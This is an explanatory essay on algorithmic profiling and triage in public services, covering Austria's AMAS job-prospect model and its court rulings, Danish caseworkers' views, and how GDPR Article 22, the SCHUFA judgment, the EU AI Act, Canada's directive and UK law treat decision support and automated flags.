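Synthesis Forschung, the research firm that built the model, published one version of its formula in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. Being a woman subtracted 0.14, and care duties, which counted only for women, subtracted another 0.15. Being 30 to 49 subtracted 0.13, and being 50 or over subtracted 0.70. Compared with Austrian citizenship, citizenship of another EU country added 0.16 and citizenship of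 a country outside the EU subtracted 0.05.

These amounts are hard to interpret on their own, so the table applies them to an invented Austrian man under 30 with a 60% chance of finding work, and then to people who differ from him only in the ways listed.

| Person | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Austrian man under 30 | 60% |
| Austrian woman under 30 | 57% |
| The same woman with care duties | 53% |
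| The same woman with care duties, aged 50 or over | 36% |
| The same woman with care duties, aged 50 or over, from outside the EU | 35% |

Age matters far more than sex or nationality in this version. The figures describe how often similar people found jobs in the past. Discrimination by employers could explain part of the differences, so the figures do not show that women or older people are worse workers.

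AMAS used its estimates to sort people into groups with high, medium or low job prospects. Those with high prospects were to get help finding a job quickly, and those with medium prospects were to get the most support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people with low prospects could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training.

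A lower estimate could therefore help someone or harm them. In the published model, the high group began at a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. A man with a 67% chance would be in that group, while an otherwise identical woman, with 64%, would be in the medium group and get more support. Near the boundary between medium and low, she could lose access to training because of a similar deduction. AMS protected some young people from this by moving anyone under 25 who would have been in the low group to the medium group.

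### Who decided in Austria?

AMS argued that its counsellors made the decisions and that AMAS only informed them. Under AMS guidelines, a counsellor had to discuss the result with the job seeker, consider what the model left out, and make the final assessment. If the job seeker disagreed with that assessment, the counsellor had to record this in their written agreement.

The Austrian data protection authority accepted that the guidelines gave counsellors the final say, but argued that these were internal instructions and that nobody outside could check whether counsellors followed them. It also argued that counsellors with less time for each interview might routinely adopt the result. Since the groups had different access to support, a job seeker could miss out on a course because the counsellor accepted the result, even if the counsellor never directly refused the course.

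AMS wrote a script for its counsellors that fits this criticism better than it fits AMS's own argument. If a job seeker asked, "Why do you rate my chances this way?", the counsellor was to reply that this was not a personal assessment but the result of a probability calculation. The reply accurately described where the estimate came from, but a job seeker who heard it would have little reason to think that the counsellor had made the assessment or that arguing would change it.

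The dispute went through four rulings.

In August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority said that profiling produced new information about people and that a law had to expressly allow this. It also considered AMAS a case of automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that existing law let AMS use the data and that counsellors, not the software, made the decision. It considered the risk of counsellors routinely accepting the software's results a separate matter from whether the system was lawful.

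In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It agreed that AMS could lawfully process the data, but not that the counsellors' final say settled whether Article 22 applied. Following the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores two weeks earlier, it held that calculating the estimate could itself be an automated decision if the estimate largely determined the person's group. The counsellors' training might be evidence that they did not rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else counsellors considered or how much weight they gave it, so it had to hear the case again.

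On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time after examining how counsellors were supposed to use the system. According to PPC Land, the court found that counsellors always interviewed job seekers before assessing their chances and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the estimate. They could also see an explanation of the result and ask a specialist in their office to check it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and AMS monitored those corrections so it could intervene if counsellors were accepting results routinely. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

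These safeguards address several possible reasons for a low override rate. Monitoring in particular could have revealed an office where counsellors never disagreed with the software. But the court also relied on the lack of any sign that counsellors would treat the estimate as decisive, which is weak evidence about a system that had only been piloted. Poland's system also let officials depart from the recommendation, and how rarely they did became clear only once it was used nationwide.

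Austria will not get that evidence. Because the ban covered storing the data as well as using them, AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. That presumably included any record of how often counsellors in the pilot had corrected the system. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million had been lost. He said that AMS would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead.

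### What Danish caseworkers wanted

Denmark's employment agency introduced an algorithm that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) studied caseworkers' views through a workshop with about 35 people, interviews, and observation of six meetings with job seekers. The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the job seekers were clear about what it was for.

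The workshop participants were open to some use of software. They voted on whether an algorithm should make certain decisions, advise on them or have no role. Nine would let it decide whether to request medical records, and 14 wanted only advice. For starting someone on a gentle internship, 20 out of 21 wanted advice and none would let the algorithm decide. They were most doubtful about using an algorithm when deciding whether to move someone to a less demanding internship because of their health, and 7 out of 21 wanted it to have no role there.

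These votes are a rough guide, since only nine or ten of the participants had worked in job centres. The later interviews also made the supposedly simple decisions look harder. For example, a job seeker can take a request for medical records as a sign of distrust, so a good caseworker thinks about when to ask. Another caseworker made a judgement that a set questionnaire would not have allowed for, registering a woman with a cannabis addiction as sick so that she could concentrate on treatment, although addiction alone did not excuse her from the usual duties.

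Some caseworkers feared losing their skills, as people who always use satellite navigation forget how to find their own way. One wanted advice that "should not be archived", because the caseworker was still the specialist. This is understandable, since a manager could use the record against a caseworker who rejected the advice if things went badly. That risk may make caseworkers less willing to disagree. But reviewers need the advice on file to judge its influence.

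### How advice turns into triage

The three countries' systems would have affected the same person differently. For example, a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a bad back might want to retrain as a bookkeeper. The software might rate her chances of finding work as poor, while the official who meets her thinks she would do well on the course.

In Denmark, the official could set the prediction aside and try to arrange the course within the usual rules and budget. In Poland, if the woman was in profile III, the official had to change her profile and justify the change before offering her a regular course. In Austria, the official could have offered most kinds of support without changing her group, but not an expensive specialist course.

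The Polish software was therefore decision support for the choice of profile and triage for the help that followed. The triage mattered more because officials accepted nearly every recommendation. AMAS would have been mainly decision support for the measures open to everyone and triage for the costly training that the low group could not get. The difference depends on whether an official can give someone a particular kind of help without first overriding the software, not on who has the final say over the group, which was the same in both countries.

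This also affects what a low override rate means. If the group is only advice, an official who disagrees with it can offer the woman the course anyway, and the records will show no override. If the course depends on the group, the official has to override it or she goes without training. As with the UK visa scores, an office can check which situation it is in by comparing people just above and just below a boundary. If people on one side get far more training, the grouping is determining who gets help, even if the guidelines let officials decide freely.

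Advice can become tied to the help on offer even without a law. Danish caseworkers liked the idea of using an algorithm's advice to persuade job centre managers to pay for medical records. That could help a job seeker with a complicated case. But if managers got used to seeing supporting advice from the algorithm, they might start to turn down requests that lacked it. Caseworkers could still disagree with the advice, but they would no longer be able to get the records when it didn't support their request.

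## What the law counts as an automated decision

European data protection law has special rules for decisions that software makes alone, so Austria's courts had to consider whether counsellors or software chose a job seeker's group. The EU's AI Act instead classifies a system by its intended use, and a Canadian government directive covers any system that supports a decision. One set of rules can therefore cover a tool that another does not.

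### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision if software alone made it and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or entry to a country has a legal effect. Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, which Palmiotto summarises, a decision is also significant enough if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

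Regulators treat Article 22 as a general ban, so people are protected even if they never invoke it, according to Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies will mostly need a law that authorises the decision. Even under an exception, people must have safeguards, such as the chance to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. They also have a right to know that a decision is automated and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind it.

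An office can't avoid these rules just by having an official sign the result. The regulators' guidelines, quoted by Davis and Schwemer, require human oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An official who accepts a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool has the authority to reject it, but has not considered all the data if they never open the main case record.

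National courts and regulators also examine training, reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies. Croydon's rule that a manager had to review any decision against the colour would be relevant, because it made disagreement harder. Poland's requirement that officials justify changing a profile but not accepting it would also be relevant.

Automation bias was one of the original reasons for the rule. In 1992, the European Commission, drafting the predecessor of Article 22, warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that people may give it too much weight. But automation bias arises only when a person is involved, and meaningful involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. An official who reads the whole file and still trusts the score too much may therefore make a biased decision that the rule doesn't cover.

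Favourable decisions also count. Palmiotto notes that the equivalent EU rule for law enforcement mentions "adverse" effects, while Article 22 does not. Article 22 therefore covers Norway's automatic approvals of family immigration applications, although applicants have little reason to challenge them.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding whether to lend. After a bank refused someone credit, the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 22 applied to the score or only to the bank's refusal. In December 2023 it held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in the refusal.

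The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had already argued for this result, reasoning that if a lender gives a score "paramount importance", a bad score harms the applicant as soon as the agency produces it and already determines the lender's later refusal.

This matters for decision support because an official's signature no longer settles whether a decision was automated. But Palmiotto considers SCHUFA an easy case, since the evidence showed that the bank had little discretion. It will be harder to show that software plays a determining role in an office where officials read files and sometimes disagree with it. How often they agree with it is weak evidence because, as in Allegheny County, they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

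### Does a stream or a flag count?

Decision support and triage raise different problems under Article 22. When an official refuses a visa after seeing a score, the refusal is clearly a decision with a serious effect, and the dispute is about how much the official contributed to it. When software puts an application in the slow stream, usually no official contributes to the sorting, so the dispute is about whether sorting is a decision and whether it affects the applicant enough for Article 22 to apply.

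Davis and Schwemer, writing before the judgment, argued for a broad meaning of "decision". They pointed to an explanatory passage in the GDPR, under which a decision may include a "measure", and to the law's purpose of protecting people from harmful uses of their data. They would look for any fully automated step in a process and assess its effect on the person, whatever an official does later. They cited an Amsterdam appeal court, which applied Article 22 to automated processing that preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers.

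On this view, some flags are decisions. A red rating from the UK's sham marriage tool can lead to an intrusive investigation and delay the wedding, which is a significant effect even if the Home Office later accepts the marriage as genuine. A flag on a Universal Credit advance is a weaker example, because the delay is typically a day, which is unpleasant for someone without money for food but hardly has a lasting impact.

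The opposing argument starts from the ordinary meaning of "decision". Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar, describes a decision about a person as taking a particular attitude or stance towards them, and distinguishes it from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off" a decision. Sending a complicated file to a senior official looks like preparation. Critics can also object that if every automated step counts as a decision, the word "solely" loses its purpose. Davis and Schwemer reply that the official's later decision would still fall outside Article 22, and that an automated step would be covered only if it had a significant effect of its own.

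SCHUFA does not clearly support either side, because the score in that case largely settled the outcome. Croydon's unfavourable red rating did not, since officials approved many red applications. They approved nearly all the green ones, so the favourable green rating came closer to settling the outcome and looks more like a decision.

A flag that triggers an intrusive investigation or a long suspension of payments probably ought to count as an automated decision. A stream that changes only the grade of the official handling a case and the time available for it is much harder to fit into Article 22, because its effect on any one person is hard to show. Suppose the slow stream raises the risk of a wrongful refusal from 2% to 5%. Of every 100 eligible applicants in it, five are refused, three of them because of the stream, but none of the five can prove they are among the three.

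One of the uncertainties identified in *Is That Your Final Decision?* affects who is protected here. All 100 applicants could be protected if potential effects are enough, but if only actual effects count, the protection covers just three people, and nobody can identify them.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies largely regardless of whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The list includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, assessing the risk posed by someone entering the EU, and helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

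Adding an official to the process doesn't take a system off this list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so that oversight can't also be the reason for exempting them.

Systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision are exempt. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, assess for themselves whether it qualifies.

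The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour, health or finances. Giving a named traveller a risk score is profiling, though sorting people by age may not be. Most risk-based triage therefore cannot use the exemption, however early in the process it happens. The table shows how the draft guidelines classify some uses similar to those in public offices.

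| What the AI system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation | High-risk |
| Recommends which person should assess a benefit application | Not on the list |
| Ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying | High-risk |
| Sorts visa files by public, objective criteria without choosing the procedure | Exempt |
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
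| Infers an asylum seeker's likely origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that an official must also review | Exempt |
| Produces neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt |

The treatment of benefit flags is clearer than under Article 22. The Commission reasons that a flag determines whether an application faces extra scrutiny and whether it faces delay, suspension or possible refusal, even though a person judges whether there was fraud.

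The draft's treatment of case allocation is less convincing. Recommending who should assess a benefit application is harmless if every official has the same time and makes the same checks, but it can affect the result if one official has six minutes and another has eighteen. The draft is stricter about visas, where software that assigns files is exempt only if it does not determine the procedure or otherwise steer the examination. The same condition would make sense for benefits.

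The exemption for summaries depends on officials reading the material themselves, which is the work a summary is supposed to reduce. The draft also exempts software that organises asylum files only if it omits nothing, a condition no summary can meet. In the invented asylum interview, the summary contained no opinion about the woman's credibility, but the official disbelieved her because it left out the bribe. The Commission does not, however, exempt systems that prioritise issues in a live case, and a summary arguably does this by selecting which answers to include.

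Developers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If an AI model calculates overstaying rates for groups of travellers and simple rules then flag individuals based on those rates, the Commission would classify the combination as high-risk.

Rules that use no AI may fall outside the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The Commission accepts that not every automated decision-making system does this. Hildebrandt warned of this gap in 2022. Poland's points formula would probably be excluded, as would the UK's visa routing rules if an EU country used them, although sorting people with such software can have consequences as serious as using a machine-learning model. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

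### When these rules apply

The guidelines are persuasive but not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

An amending law has also postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July. The new date, which covers systems used in migration and essential public services, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

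Public bodies may have longer to comply for systems they already use. The European Commission's draft guidelines give 2 August 2030 as the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A benefit office could therefore keep using its current fraud model for several years before these obligations apply, though the GDPR applies throughout.

### Canada's broader test

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point in the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes in the scope both triage, such as sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, and decision support, such as giving an official a score, recommendation or summary. The directive applies whether the system uses a set of rules or a neural network.

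The guide also treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so a system that helps choose whom to investigate supports a decision whether or not the investigation leads to a penalty. This avoids much of the European argument about flags.

The Directive does not cover triage that applies legislated rules requiring no judgement, such as those based on an applicant's age or province. It also excludes national security systems and certain institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. It covers systems from before April 2020 only if the department has significantly modified them since.

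That last condition affects both of IRCC's tools. The visa triage system dates from 2018, but IRCC extended it to applicants from every country in 2022, and the guide counts a change in the people affected as a significant modification. Chinook, also from 2018, presents information from several sources to an officer. That function is in scope, so whether the Directive covers Chinook depends on how much IRCC has changed it.

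Departments must assess a covered system's impact, publish information about it, ensure its quality and offer people a way to challenge decisions. These duties are useful, but applying them to many systems does not guarantee that each one is examined closely. When IRCC assessed the visa model, for example, it overlooked how automatic approvals might disadvantage applicants who don't get them.

### The UK's revised rules

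The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless they use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They must still give people information about the decision and allow them to comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

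The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. As a result, the definition could cover some decision support where officials rely heavily on a score. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account, but they don't have to follow it.

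The Act does not expressly say whether assigning a case to a stream or flagging it is a decision. When DWP's software approves a request for a benefit advance, the applicant has received an automated decision. If the software flags the request instead, the applicant waits longer for an employee's decision and may have less protection, because the safeguards then apply only if the flag itself counts as a decision or the employee's involvement is not meaningful.

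### A worked example: the EU travel authorisation

People who can visit most of Europe without a visa will need an authorisation from the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) before they travel. As Palmiotto explains, software will compare each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist, and screening rules that identify people who fit risk profiles concerning security, irregular migration and public health.

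If the software finds no match, it will issue the authorisation automatically. If it finds a match, called a hit, an official in one of the participating countries will approve or refuse the application. The table uses invented numbers to show how Article 22 would apply to 100,000 applications.

| Result | Applications | Who decides | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hit | 95,000 | Software | Yes, but EU law authorises the approval |
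| Hit, then approval | 4,500 | Official | Only if the hit itself counts as a decision |
| Hit, then refusal | 500 | Official | Only if the hit counts or largely determined the refusal |

Article 22 clearly covers the 95,000 people whose applications were granted. It covers the 4,500 who had to wait, perhaps missing a flight, only on a broad reading. A hit alone determines who waits for an official, but it does not usually lead to a refusal, since officials refused one in ten applications with a hit.

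The type of hit also affects how well the official can correct a mistake. If a database wrongly lists a passport as stolen, the official can check with the country that issued it. If a traveller fits a risk profile, there may be no mistake to find, because the traveller does resemble people who overstayed in the past. The official must then decide how much, if at all, the resemblance matters for someone who may fully intend to go home.

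The AI Act could apply whether or not an official takes over. The Commission's draft classifies AI that flags named travellers during travel authorisation as high-risk, including systems that combine AI-generated group statistics with ordinary rules. If people wrote all the profiles and rules without AI, the Act would probably not apply. A test like Canada's would cover the screening either way.

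None of this has been tried on real applicants, because ETIAS is not yet operating. Euronews reported an indefinite delay in August 2026 (*Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*). In mid-October, ETIAS still had no confirmed launch date and applications were not open (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*).

### Learning that software was involved

People can use a right to contest a decision only if they know what to contest. Software output is easier to discover when an authority uses it as evidence, because the authority has to present it or refer to it. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, who lost their refugee status in Canada, knew that the case against them relied on a comparison of photographs, so they could question its reliability and ask how the government had produced it.

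The government refused to disclose its method, citing privacy law, and the refugee tribunal accepted the refusal. In 2022, Canada's Federal Court set aside the tribunal's decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. Disclosure was not automatic even here, but the women had a specific piece of evidence to dispute, and a court could examine how the tribunal had treated it.

Couples sorted by the UK's sham marriage tool are in a weaker position. The Home Office can tell a couple that it is investigating them without mentioning that software selected them. During the investigation, the couple can show that their relationship is genuine, but not that the tool selected them wrongly.

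The Public Law Project took years to learn how the tool worked, according to an article from the Legal Action Group, a legal charity. It made a series of freedom of information requests between 2020 and 2022, and one internal review took nearly eight months. The Home Office's equality assessment mentioned eight criteria but revealed only two, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. A later response showed that the tool was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that bias in its training data was a continuing concern.

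Some of this information was soon out of date. In early 2023 the Home Office said that the tool used six criteria, without explaining when or why it had changed them. The equality assessment had suggested that staff did not review every red rating before an investigation, but the Home Office now said that this review had been compulsory since "at least the end of 2021".

That change could affect the legal position of everyone rated red. If nobody reviewed a rating, software alone chose the couple for investigation, so there is a strong case for applying Article 22. Once an official reviews each rating, the Home Office can argue that a person makes the choice. Whether the review is meaningful depends on what the official sees. An official who sees only the same six criteria has little basis for disagreeing with the tool, but reading the couple's file might reveal a good explanation for their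 separate travel.

Hildebrandt points out that other data protection rights still apply when Article 22 does not. A couple could ask for their personal data, which might include the rating, but they would first have to suspect that a rating existed. The Home Office could solve this by adding a sentence to its letter saying that software had helped select them for investigation. This would reveal none of the criteria, and it would let lawyers and charities compare the couples who received such letters and look for patterns.
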